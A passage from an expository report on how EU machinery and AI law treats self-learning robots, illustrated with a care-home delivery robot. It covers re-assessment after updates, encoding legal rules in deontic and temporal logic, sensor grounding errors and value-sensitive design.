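The AI Act's test would cover more of a learning robot's changes, because it has no condition about guards, but applying it also requires that someone can trace the change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk software agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It also notes that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on systems whose behaviour changes as they run. The paper's analysis concerns software, but a robot that rewrites its own policy without keeping a record of the changes would have the same problem.

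### The 2026 move to machinery law

Until July 2026, a robot with a learned safety component was subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. AI systems in products covered by Section A laws come under the full high-risk rules, whereas only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to those in products covered by Section B laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

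The European Commission must now write AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers from the legislators. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amending articles, these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list leaves out Articles 3(23) and 43(4), which cover substantial modification. Unless the Commission or the legislators add something, the machinery definition of substantial modification, including its awkward condition about guards, will still determine when a robot needs a new assessment.

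The move is meant to avoid duplicate work. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. The move may reduce work less than this suggests. Writing before the change, Mahler found that an AI-based emergency stop would follow the machinery procedure anyway, with the AI Act's requirements added. He did find that the two laws' requirements overlapped. Both called for human oversight and records, but they differed on which data to record and for how long, and he expected this to cause companies practical difficulty.

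The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the move in an article in Social Europe. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. The unions argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that the transfer could weaken its safeguards, and that technical standards cannot create protections the law leaves out. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take systems like the forklift's braking out of the high-risk category.

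The Machinery Regulation sets limits on learning and requires safety decisions to be recorded, so the unions go too far in claiming that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The recording rules would help with the forklift, provided that its AI counts as self-evolving. The unions are right that the Regulation lacks counterparts to the AI Act's rules on data governance and bias. Their concern about a gap until 2028 needs qualifying, because the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products only start to apply on 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the move will not have postponed those protections. The larger uncertainty is how faithfully the delegated acts will reproduce them.

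In the meantime, a robot maker faces the following rules:

- Until 19 January 2027, the Machinery Directive of 2006.
- From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, including its limits on learning, its logs and its rule on substantial modification.
- By 2 August 2028, the additional AI requirements from the delegated acts.

Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation itself, makers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. In early 2026 most of these standards were still working drafts, and Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies were aiming to finish them by the end of the year.

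The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects this regime. The delegated acts concern AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of a machine, and such a system is high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment. If frozen models are not self-evolving, many of them will not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the new AI requirements.

### Surgical robots

Where more specific EU law covers the same risks, it takes precedence over the Machinery Regulation. For a surgical robot, which is a medical device, that law is the Medical Device Regulation. Mahler mentions that a medical robot could fall under the machinery, medical-device and AI laws at once.

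*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the move of machinery to Section B, but the AI Act's list of product laws also includes medical-device law. The AI Act's test can therefore still matter for a surgical robot whose AI is high-risk. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot and surgical robot each receive an unplanned update that makes their movements less accurate but doesn't create a need for a new guard. The delivery robot's update would probably not be a substantial modification under machinery law. The surgical robot's lower accuracy could affect its compliance with the AI Act's requirements and so require a new assessment.

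### Three changes in the care home

Suppose the care-home robot's maker stated before sale that it would retrain the policy twice a year, assessed the risks of doing so and set the tests that each version must pass. A June release that stays within this plan and passes the tests is a pre-determined change in AI Act terms, and is not a substantial modification under either law.

The result differs if the June release also lets residents hold on to the robot for support as they walk to lunch. Under the AI Act's test, the intended purpose has changed from carrying meals to supporting people, so the robot would need a new assessment. Under machinery law, a new purpose alone would not make the change a substantial modification. But a resident's weight could tip the robot over. If the maker has to add measures to keep it stable, the change meets the fourth condition and would count as a substantial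 modification, unless the maker can exempt it by planning the release after the sale.

Gradual on-site learning is harder to classify. The maker designed the robot to learn, so every shorter route it finds is arguably planned. If a particular route was not planned, it is unclear who made the change, because the rule assigns duties to a natural or legal person who modifies a machine, and no one did anything on the day the route changed. The better approach under the Machinery Regulation is to ask whether the maker has met the design requirements. If the robot has learned to drive dangerously fast near people, the maker has failed to prevent a hazardous change, whether or not it counts as a substantial modification.

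The route past the bathrooms creates no physical danger, but the Machinery Regulation's protection of health and safety extends to the psychological stress of contact with a machine. The Regulation might therefore cover a resident's distress, but it would not cover a loss of privacy alone. If the AI Act's high-risk rules applied, the provider would also have to consider the risk to fundamental rights.

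The home makes the last change itself. Lunch has been arriving cold, so the manager opens the settings menu and raises the robot's speed limit near people to 0.8 m/s. The maker should have made this impossible, since the ban on hazardous changes to settings covers operators too. If the menu allowed it, the fault lies at least partly in the design.

Now suppose the maker had locked the setting and the home hired a technician to bypass the lock. The change is digital, the maker did not plan it, and it increases the risk. If the faster robot needs an additional protective device that requires changes to its safety control system, whoever made the change legally becomes its manufacturer and must have it assessed again. That could be the home or the technician's firm, and neither is likely to have the test data for the assessment. If the robot needs no such device, the change does not trigger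 a new assessment, even though the residents face the same extra risk.

### When an updated robot is still the same robot

Applying a rule about re-assessment requires deciding whether the robot is still the one that passed. Ferrario argues that the AI Act's rules on substantial modification already cover whether a system remains the same over time, but that the Act lacks a test for whether two systems count as the same at a single moment.

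Ferrario defines a system's identity by its purpose, the requirements for its proper functioning, and how well it meets them. A system remains the same over time if all three stay the same, and two systems are the same at a given moment if all three match. In his hypothetical case, a hospital's triage software is retrained overnight for a month while the hospital's engineers modify it without the provider's oversight. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full re-assessment. By Ferrario's criteria, it is probably no longer the same system, because the updates added new fairness constraints and a new form of explanation to its requirements.

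Robots that learn on site raise the question of whether two of them count as the same system at a given moment. Suppose two care homes buy the same model in March, and by June only one of the robots has learned to cut through the day room. If that robot knocks over a resident, does the maker have to act on the other? The Machinery Regulation requires each machine to carry a model, series or type designation and any serial number it has, but none of these shows differences in what the robots have learned. Ferrario would compare the two robots' purpose, requirements and present performance before treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

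He suggests measuring performance by combining qualities such as accuracy, safety and robustness into one level with a few steps. Small fluctuations within a step would need no action, but a drop to a lower step would be a reason to consider a new conformity assessment. Makers would then not need a re-assessment for every trivial change. However, he accepts that a temporary decline in one quality may be tolerable while the others remain high, so the combined level, like the averaged measure of forgetting, could hide the loss of one vital skill, such as responding to the fire alarm. Safety-critical behaviour would need its own minimum, which no gain elsewhere could offset.

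Ferrario also argues that vague rules may encourage firms to exploit the ambiguity to avoid re-assessment, since a new certificate costs money and disrupts their work. He is reasoning from incentives and reports no firm that has done this, but the legal texts do leave room for it. A maker could describe its planned changes so broadly, for instance as "optimisation of routes and speeds", that almost anything the robot learns would seem foreseen. The duty to assess the risks of foreseen changes discourages this, because a broader plan requires a broader assessment. However, where no notified body takes part, the maker judges its own assessment.

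A maker could also split a large change into small ones. Ten updates that each bring the robot 5 cm closer to the residents' armchairs would reduce its clearance from 90 cm to 40 cm, and no single step would look substantial. Neither definition mentions accumulated changes. An assessor could detect the total change by comparing each version with the original baseline rather than the previous version.

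### Change plans and reporting in other fields

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In its August 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites, so in principle a plan can include on-site learning.

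This resembles the AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes, except that the FDA reviews the plan before the maker may rely on it. Under the Machinery Regulation, if a robot is outside the categories that require third-party assessment, its maker alone decides which changes it has foreseen. A regulator who reviewed the care-home robot's plan could object to "optimisation of routes and speeds" before the robot had learned anything.

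Vehicle rules rely more on reports from the road. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems to report certain crashes, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report on safety in service. Crash reports can reveal a dangerous change that nobody planned or noticed, but only after a collision. If the care-home robot began passing armchairs too fast, a crash-reporting rule would not require a report until the robot hit someone.

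## What can legal rules written as code show?

If the legal rules for a robot are written as code, an auditor can check every recorded trip against them, including trips on which nobody was hurt, and can use the same code before and after an update to the robot's policy. What the check proves depends on whether the records are accurate and on how the encoder interpreted the rules.

Two formal languages suit the care-home robot. A program using defeasible deontic logic can work out from a list of facts what the robot must do, what it may do, and what it must do after a breach. A program using signal temporal logic can calculate from a recorded trip by how much the robot met or broke a numerical rule.

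### Duties, exceptions and breaches

"Deontic" means about duty and permission, and a defeasible conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Lawyers reason this way when they apply a general rule until someone points to an exception. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a ban on private cars on polluted weekends, with permission to drive in an emergency.

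The bedroom rule has the same shape. Suppose the home decides that the robot may enter with the resident's consent, and also in an emergency, for instance to bring a telephone to someone who has fallen. One encoding is:

- r₁: AtBedroom ⇒O ¬Enter
- r₂: AtBedroom, Consent ⇒P Enter
- r₃: AtBedroom, Emergency ⇒P Enter
- r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₁

The conditions are on the left of each arrow and the conclusion is on the right. The arrow ⇒O creates a duty, ⇒P creates a permission, ¬ means "not", and > means that the first rule overrides the second if they conflict.

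At a bedroom door with no other facts, only r₁ applies and the robot must stay out. If a resident has fallen, r₃ also applies and defeats r₁, so the robot may go in but doesn't have to. If the encoder had written r₃ as an obligation (⇒O), the robot would break a rule every time it left an emergency to the staff.

Leaving out the last line would cause a subtler fault, because the duty to stay out and the permission to enter would block each other and the program could derive neither. Governatori and colleagues would call entering weakly permitted, because no prohibition can be derived. A strong permission comes from a rule that explicitly grants it. The robot could go through the door with either kind of permission, but an auditor should treat a weak permission that arises from a deadlock as a gap in the encoding.

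The logic also has an operator, ⊗, for what the robot owes after a breach. The encoder could extend the first rule:

r₁: AtBedroom ⇒O ¬Enter ⊗ Leave

A single rule can require a robot to stay out of an area and, if it enters anyway, to leave. A robot that wrongly enters and then leaves has still complied with this rule, though to a lower degree than one that stayed outside. If the person encoding the law writes the duty to leave as a separate rule, entering remains a breach whatever the robot does next.

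Governatori and colleagues illustrate the difference with a customer who pays an invoice late but adds the interest that the contract requires. In their view, the customer has kept the contract. That makes sense for money, but a robot that leaves a bedroom does not give the resident her privacy back, so separate rules suit the care home better. The choice appears in the code as a single symbol, but it is a legal one and a lawyer should make it.

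Once the rules are written, a program can check them quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a 2022 paper that applies the logic to learning agents, describes a program called SPINdle that takes the facts and rules and labels each conclusion as provable or not. Governatori and colleagues show that, for their version of the logic, computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

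### Permission in temporal logic

The first version of the bedroom rule, "at every moment, if the robot is in a bedroom, it has permission", was written in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time and which engineers widely use to verify software and robots. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that one common kind, linear temporal logic, may be unsuitable for legal norms. People can break a norm without making the system of norms inconsistent, and they can sometimes make up for the breach.

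He invents a privacy act to show the problem. The act forbids a firm from collecting personal information without a court order, but a firm that has done so can make up for it by destroying the information unread. The act also forbids collecting medical information, unless the firm has permission to collect personal information. A firm with no court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for the first breach, but the firm never had permission to collect personal information, so it still broke the rule on medical information.

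In the temporal version that Governatori examines, "forbidden" becomes "never happens" and "permitted" becomes "happens at some time". Because the firm did collect personal information, the formulas count that collection as permitted, and the collection of medical information along with it. The equivalent in the care home would be a rule that lets the robot's camera record only in rooms the robot may enter. If the robot entered a room unlawfully, the formulas would count the entry as permitted, and therefore the recording too.

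The original bedroom formula avoids this problem because it treats permission as a separate fact, which may be false while the robot is in the room. The formula can't establish whether the robot had permission, but the two kinds of logic can be used together, with deontic rules deriving the permission and the formula checking the robot's movements against it.

Engineers who work with temporal logic can handle conflicts between rules by ranking them. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that compares possible manoeuvres on the highest-priority driving rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie. When a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, the best manoeuvre avoids a collision, goes around the vehicle and returns to the lane, but it still breaches the rule about staying in the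 lane. Under a deontic encoding with an exception for blocked lanes, the same manoeuvre would involve no breach. An auditor who compares breach counts from two makers therefore has to know which approach each maker used.

### Scoring a recorded trip

Signal temporal logic applies to quantities that vary over time, such as speed and distance. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that a formula can receive a score as well as a verdict of true or false. A positive score means the robot kept the rule, a negative score means it broke the rule, and the size of the score shows by how much.

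The care-home speed rule is "always, if d ≤ 1 then v ≤ 0.5", where d is the distance to the nearest person and v is the robot's speed. Its score comes from three steps:

1. Rewrite each comparison as a number that is positive when the comparison holds. "d ≤ 1" becomes 1 − d, and "v ≤ 0.5" becomes 0.5 − v.
2. Score "if A then B" as the larger of minus A's score and B's score, the standard definition given in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). Here that is max(d − 1, 0.5 − v), so the robot can keep the rule by staying far enough away or by going slowly enough.
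3. Score "always" as the lowest value over the whole trip.

The score of a trip is therefore:

min over time of max(d − 1, 0.5 − v)

Suppose the robot passes a resident and its log has three readings.

| Reading | d | v | d − 1 | 0.5 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

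The trip's score is +0.05, the lowest figure in the last column. At the first reading the robot was moving at 0.8 m/s, but it was too far from the resident for the limit to apply.

Now a policy update makes the robot slow down a little later, so its speed at the second reading is 0.55. The two values for that reading become −0.10 and −0.05. The larger, −0.05, is also the score of the trip. The score is negative, so the robot has broken the rule, and the auditor can find this out without changing the encoding.

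The calculation treats metres and metres per second as plain numbers, so the choice of units affects the size of the margin but not the verdict. If the encoder measured distance in centimetres, being 5 cm outside the zone would contribute 5 to the comparison instead of 0.05. Scores from two versions of a robot are comparable only if the encoder uses the same units for both.

The lowest value also does not show how often or for how long the robot broke the rule. A trip with one reading of −0.05 gets the same score as a trip with fifty such readings. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. More simply, an auditor could report the number of negative readings beside the score. Neither method would detect a burst of speed between two readings, because the log does not record it.

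### A breach that disappears from the log

Suppose the distance sensor also reads 0.9 m as 1.05 m on the updated robot's trip. The second row of the log now has d − 1 = +0.05 and 0.5 − v = −0.05. The larger is +0.05, so the trip scores +0.05, the same as before the update. The formula, the arithmetic and the software that applied them were all correct, but because the distance reading was wrong, the score does not show that the robot was speeding beside a resident.

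This is a failure of grounding, the step that turns sensor data into the facts a rule depends on. One remedy is to score a range of possible values instead of a single reading. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) defines a worst-case score, which is the lowest score any trip within the range could have, and a best-case score, which is the highest.

If the maker knows that the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.15 m either way, and the speed readings are exact, a reading of 1.05 m means a true distance between 0.90 and 1.20 m. The updated robot's trip then scores between −0.05 and +0.10, so we can't tell from the log whether the robot kept the rule. The trip before the update scores +0.05 in both the worst and best cases, because at that reading the robot was going slowly enough wherever the resident stood. The range shows a difference between the trips that the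 single score did not.

The method works only if the error limit is right. The maker probably measured it with people walking or standing in corridors. In the day room, a sensor that detects an armchair may miss the outstretched feet of the resident in it. An error limit of 0.15 m would then be too small, and the worst-case score would be too optimistic.

### A robot arm with a forbidden square

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the grounding problem. They gave a simulated robot arm a set of rules in defeasible deontic logic and counted how often it followed them. The arm pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide, to the cell opposite its starting point. They tested each version of the planner on eight such tasks with 50 variations each, for a total of 400 episodes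 per version.

The central cell lay on the direct route but was off-limits. When the sign was yellow, the arm had to push the cube to a yellow check-in cell first. If the cube had stayed out of the centre on the way, the sign turned green on arrival and the cube could then cross the centre. Otherwise, the sign turned red and the arm had to stop. If the cube was in the centre illegally, a repair duty written with ⊗ required the arm to move it to the nearest legal cell.

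The planner worked from camera images and readings of the arm's position. A neural network called a world model predicted the result of each possible push, and smaller learned components, called probes, read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the network's internal state. The law-following planner discarded any push whose predicted result would be illegal. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as a planner without the rules. Waldner and colleagues counted an episode as lawful only if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

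They then gave the same planner the cube's true position from the simulator, and it kept the law in 93% of episodes. The rules were the same in both cases, so the gap of about 28 percentage points came from relying on learned perception. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, which was often large enough to turn a push that looked legal into a breach. In the worst 1% of pushes, the error was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell.

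A safety margin recovered much of the loss. When the planner treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further, rule-keeping rose to 88.7%. The arm also completed more tasks, because fewer breaches turned the sign red and stopped it. A margin of a few centimetres would not cover the 19 cm errors, which Waldner and colleagues leave to future work.

Perception errors also created duties that should not have existed. The repair duty came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the forbidden cell. A compliance rate would not reveal this, because the arm broke no law by repairing a breach that had never happened. In the care home, a robot that wrongly classified the corridor as a bedroom might turn around there while carrying someone's lunch.

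The logic handled exceptions and changes well. When the sign forbade the centre, the law-following planner moved the cube there on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a new rule during the run that obliged the arm to return the cube to its starting cell, and withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in 112 of these it had been there lawfully until the rule changed. In 114 of the 152 episodes, the arm had moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step. The new rule required no retraining, so a maker could use the same approach when the law changes.

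For every decision, the system logged the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the conclusion. Waldner and colleagues could compare this log with the simulator's record of what had happened to tell whether a breach came from perception or from the legal reasoning. An auditor in a care home would have the log but no simulator record of the true positions to compare it with. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds, so the speed of the legal reasoning would not prevent its use on a real robot.

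The experiment tests whether an encoding can govern a robot with frozen components. Nothing in the system learned during the runs, so they provide no evidence about drift. The experiment was also run entirely in simulation, with the cube's rotation locked, and Waldner and colleagues expect further problems on physical robots.

### One rule, several readings

Even with perfect sensors, someone has to decide what "in the central cell" means. The rule could apply to the cube's centre or to any part of the cube, and to its whole path or only its resting place. Waldner and colleagues rescored the law-following planner's 400 episodes on the off-limits rule alone, using each combination.

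| When the rule applies | Centre of the cube must stay out | Whole cube must stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Along the whole path | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Only where the cube comes to rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The arm's movements were identical under all four readings of the rule, yet the rate ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. Because every reading fits the rule's wording, a maker could report 97.8% without lying, although the strictest reading is normally preferable for a restricted area.

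The care-home rules have the same ambiguity. A robot that waits in a doorway with its front wheels over the threshold may or may not count as being in the bedroom. "Within 1 m of a person" could mean 1 m from the robot's bumper or from its sensor. If the sensor is 15 cm behind the bumper, it will read 1.05 m when a person is 0.9 m from the bumper. The breach could therefore have disappeared from the log because of a difference in definitions, with no fault in the sensor.

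Waldner and colleagues recommend that every rule include the measurement its drafters intended. This would help auditors by preventing the maker from choosing a convenient interpretation after seeing the results, and by preventing a software update from changing the interpretation unnoticed. However, legislators would have to consider physical details such as bumpers and sensor positions, which they rarely do.

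### Encoding real traffic law

The laws in the grid experiment were invented for it, but researchers on automated driving have worked with real laws for longer. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) observed that traffic rules are fuzzy and poorly defined, so a car's software can't plan by them or be checked against them until someone makes them precise. They developed a method for analysing traffic rules from a legal perspective and translating them into linear temporal logic. They also produced a set of rules for dual carriageways and evaluated it on a public dataset.

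The choice of formal language limits what coded rules can express. Linear temporal logic can state that one event must follow another, but not that it must follow within three seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024) favours metric temporal logic because it adds time limits. The paper also reports that researchers had encoded by hand selected rules for intersections, motorways, safe distances and overtaking from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the German traffic regulations. These separate projects cover particular settings, and together they fall well short of a complete traffic code.

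Encoding can also improve the rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, and then combining several automata to find rules that conflict. The same method could find conflicts in the care home's rules before the robot is used. For example, one rule might oblige the robot to clear the corridor when the fire alarm sounds, while another forbids it to enter the only rooms nearby. The result would hold for any policy, because it depends only on the rules.

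### Words without fixed limits

Some legal terms are hard to write as code because their meaning cannot be settled in advance for every case. Lawyers call these terms open-textured. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) traces the idea from the philosophy of language to its use in law by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. "Reasonable" is an obvious example, but ordinary nouns can be open-textured too.

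Dutch traffic law requires drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Anyone who writes this rule as code has to replace "reasonably" with a number, such as the hardest braking a driver should have to accept, and no calculation can show which number is the correct reading of the law. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 32 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s² and about 24 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², not counting reaction time. A car that drives on when the light turns yellow 28 m ahead therefore follows the rule if the limit is set at 3 m/s² but breaks it if the limit is 4 m/s².

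One answer is to encode a precise rule that is strict enough to satisfy the law on any sensible reading of a term, even if it doesn't capture the term's whole meaning. This often works, and a care home could do it by setting a low limit on a robot's speed near people. But following a stricter rule can breach a different duty. In 2015, police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars because it was holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed for safety, but California law also forbids driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic.

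Exceptions are a harder problem, because defeasible logic is good at applying an exception that somebody has written but can't identify when a new one is needed. Dutch law has a general ban on causing danger or obstruction on the road, which can override more specific rules. Human drivers use judgement to decide when it does. Someone encoding the law would have to list those situations in advance, and the ban is general because no one can list them all.

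Court decisions fill some of the gaps, but they are often too few and too dependent on the details of each case to yield a rule that a car could apply while driving. They are more useful as test cases. Someone encoding a rule can turn the facts of a decided case into a scenario and check that the encoding gives the same result as the court.

Drivers need clear rules to coordinate with each other, so most traffic rules are fairly concrete, and their open texture raises no question of interpretation on most journeys. A care home has no comparable code. The bedroom rule already depends on the meaning of "consent" and "emergency", and the people who must give consent may be confused, half asleep or hard of hearing.

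The word "bedroom" can also cause errors. Suppose that during a flu outbreak, the home puts two beds behind a curtain in the day room. The robot's map still labels the area a day room, so r₁ does not apply, and the robot drives past the beds on the shortcut it learned in May. A nurse would see at once that the rule should cover these beds. The encoding gives the wrong answer even though every sensor reading is accurate and the robot has broken no written rule.

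### The encoding after a policy update

A policy update does not change the wording of the rules or the logic that connects them. An auditor could check both by writing fifty short lists of facts, having a lawyer decide each case, and running the encoding on the same lists. The lawyer would also find these lists easier to check than formulas; Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret signal temporal logic. Because the encoding's answers do not depend on the robot's policy, the auditor needs to repeat the exercise only when the law, the home's rules or the encoding changes.

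A proof or test that a particular policy satisfies the encoding is different, because it no longer applies once that policy changes. Waldner and colleagues' results illustrate how little the rules alone determine a robot's behaviour. They also tried a planner that penalised each breach, so it could break a rule when the shortcut was worth the penalty. Under the strictest reading of the off-limits rule, the law-following planner stayed out of the centre in 65.5% of episodes, the penalised planner in 44.8%, and the planner that ignored the law in 11.3%, yet the maker's certificate could list the same encoding for all three.

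Grounding can fail after an update even if the maker doesn't change the sensors. If one neural network handles both perception and action, new training may change how the robot recognises people. If perception is separate and frozen, the new policy can still take the robot to places where its perception is less accurate, as the day-room shortcut might.

The same applies to thresholds that engineers have tuned. The legal limit of 0.5 m/s remains binding whatever the robot learns. But the 4 cm margin in the grid experiment suited the errors of one world model on one set of tasks, and the 0.15 m sensor tolerance in the care home is based on the maker's tests in corridors. After an update, someone has to measure the errors again and adjust the margins. Even the legal limit may protect people less than its drafters expected if the robot now approaches them from behind or crosses a floor where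 it takes longer to stop.

Cases that nobody encoded matter more as the robot learns. In March it stayed in the corridors, so the people who encoded the rules may never have needed to ask whether a curtained corner counted as a bedroom. Each new route can raise a question that was irrelevant when they wrote the rules, and the log will not show it because the robot will appear to have complied.

An auditor can still use an old encoding to compare the policies from before and after the update. Scoring trips from both periods with the same formula, units and definitions makes the comparison fair, provided the recorded distances are right. To check the care-home robot's distances, the auditor could place an independent sensor in the day room for a week and compare its readings with the robot's log. This would have shown that the resident the robot recorded at 1.05 m was actually at 0.9 m.

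## What can value-sensitive design records show?

A value record explains why a robot's rules exist, so an auditor can use it to question behaviour that breaks none of them, such as the care-home robot's route past the bathrooms. But the designers finished the record before the robot began to learn, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of what residents now experience.

### Three kinds of investigation

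Friedman and Hendry (2019) set out the method behind such records in *Value Sensitive Design*. Friedman and others have developed the method since the 1990s, mostly for information systems. Friedman and Hendry define a value as anything that matters to people in their lives, with an emphasis on morality. Designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, in any order, and use what they learn from each to revise the others.

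In a conceptual investigation, the designers decide whose interests are at stake and define the values in question. Definitions of the same value can differ a lot. One research team defined trust online as a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to others but believes they mean no harm. A US computer science board used the word for systems that work correctly, safely and reliably. A robot could meet the board's definition while residents were afraid of it. For the care home, the designers might define dignity to mean that nobody sees, handles or hurries a resident in a way the resident would not accept.

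In empirical investigations, researchers use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how people understand a value and which values they put first. Researchers can also compare what people say with what people do. For example, carers may say they always close the door before washing a resident, but a week of observation may show that they often leave it open.

Technical investigations examine how features of a product help or hinder a value. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a video link between offices. A blurred picture can show that a colleague is in without revealing much about what they are doing, so it balances privacy against the group's wish to know who is around.

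The designers also have to decide whom to consult. Direct stakeholders use the system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Friedman and Hendry define both by role, so one person can be both at different times. A care home resident is a direct stakeholder when she takes her lunch from the robot, and an indirect one when it passes her open door while a carer washes her. Designers who interviewed her only about meals would probably miss her concerns about privacy.

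Friedman and Hendry also want designers to be open about their own values and those of the project's sponsor. In the care home, the sponsor wants efficiency, and a training reward that counts seconds reflects only that value. If the record stated this, an auditor would know which of the values the robot's training rewarded.

Friedman and Hendry write that designers who use value-sensitive design still need to explore how to involve people with limited cognition, such as those with dementia. In a care home where many residents have dementia, the design record may depend on what relatives and staff believe the residents would want.

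### From dignity to a test

Engineers cannot test for dignity until someone has made it specific. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy for this purpose (Delft Design for Values, 2018). It translates a value into norms, and norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, housing for hens, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space. An engineer could turn that norm into a minimum floor area for each bird.

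A hierarchy for the care-home robot, with a test added at the bottom, might look like this.

| Level | Care-home robot (invented) |
|---|---|
| Value | Dignity |
| Norm | The robot should not intrude on residents during personal care, such as washing and dressing |
| Requirements | At a closed door, it waits until someone opens it. At an open door, it stops outside, announces itself once in a quiet voice and waits for someone to take the delivery. It stores no images of the room. |
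| Test | 50 deliveries to closed doors and 50 to open doors, without a breach |

Each requirement serves the norm, and the norm serves the value, but nobody can deduce the requirements from the value. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, describes each step from value to requirement as a translation. Another team could have started from dignity and required the robot to call only at times each resident had chosen.

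The hierarchy therefore depends on a judgement that a robot that meets the requirements will also respect the norm in this home. The hundred trials can test whether the robot meets the requirements, but not whether that judgement is correct.

### IEEE 7000 and care-centred design

Friedman and Hendry report that engineers placed value-sensitive design at the centre of work on a standard at the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The IEEE published the standard in 2021 as IEEE 7000. A maker who follows it describes how and where people will use the system, collects and ranks the values of those it affects, turns these values into requirements, and treats threats to them as risks to control in the design. The maker records these decisions in a value register, so a reader can trace a requirement back to the value behind it. Because the standard covers the design process, following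 it does not show that a robot has reached any particular level of dignity.

Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted value-sensitive design to care robots, and *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists her work among the method's newer developments. Her version starts from a care practice, such as lifting or feeding someone, and examines how a robot would change it. It takes four elements of good care from the ethics of care: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness, which concerns how the person receives the care.

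This version would suit the delivery robot better than a general list of values. The older list that Friedman and colleagues drew up for information systems has thirteen values, including privacy, courtesy and calmness, but not dignity. A designer who studied bringing towels as a care practice would also notice that a carer who finds a resident half-dressed puts the towels down outside and comes back later. Replacing the carer with a robot removes this attentiveness unless somebody designs it into the robot.

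An auditor may find that the maker has no value-sensitive design records. Friedman and Hendry mention a small 2010 survey that suggested the method had little influence outside universities, and they admit that company secrecy makes its present use in industry hard to judge. Eide and Holt cite an analysis of 20 recent European research projects on robots for elder care, which found that the projects gave limited attention to ethical and legal questions.

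### Intended, embodied and realised values

One account in the philosophy of technology distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those the designers set out to serve. A product embodies a value if people designed it for that value and, because of the design, using it properly serves that value. Realised values are those the product serves in daily use.

Suppose the designers give the robot a spoken announcement so that it won't startle anyone. If the voice is so loud that the whole corridor hears what room 12 has ordered, the design does not embody dignity, however good the designers' intentions. If the designers set the voice to be quiet but a carer turns it up to hear it from the kitchen, the design does embody dignity in this respect, but the home does not realise that value in practice.

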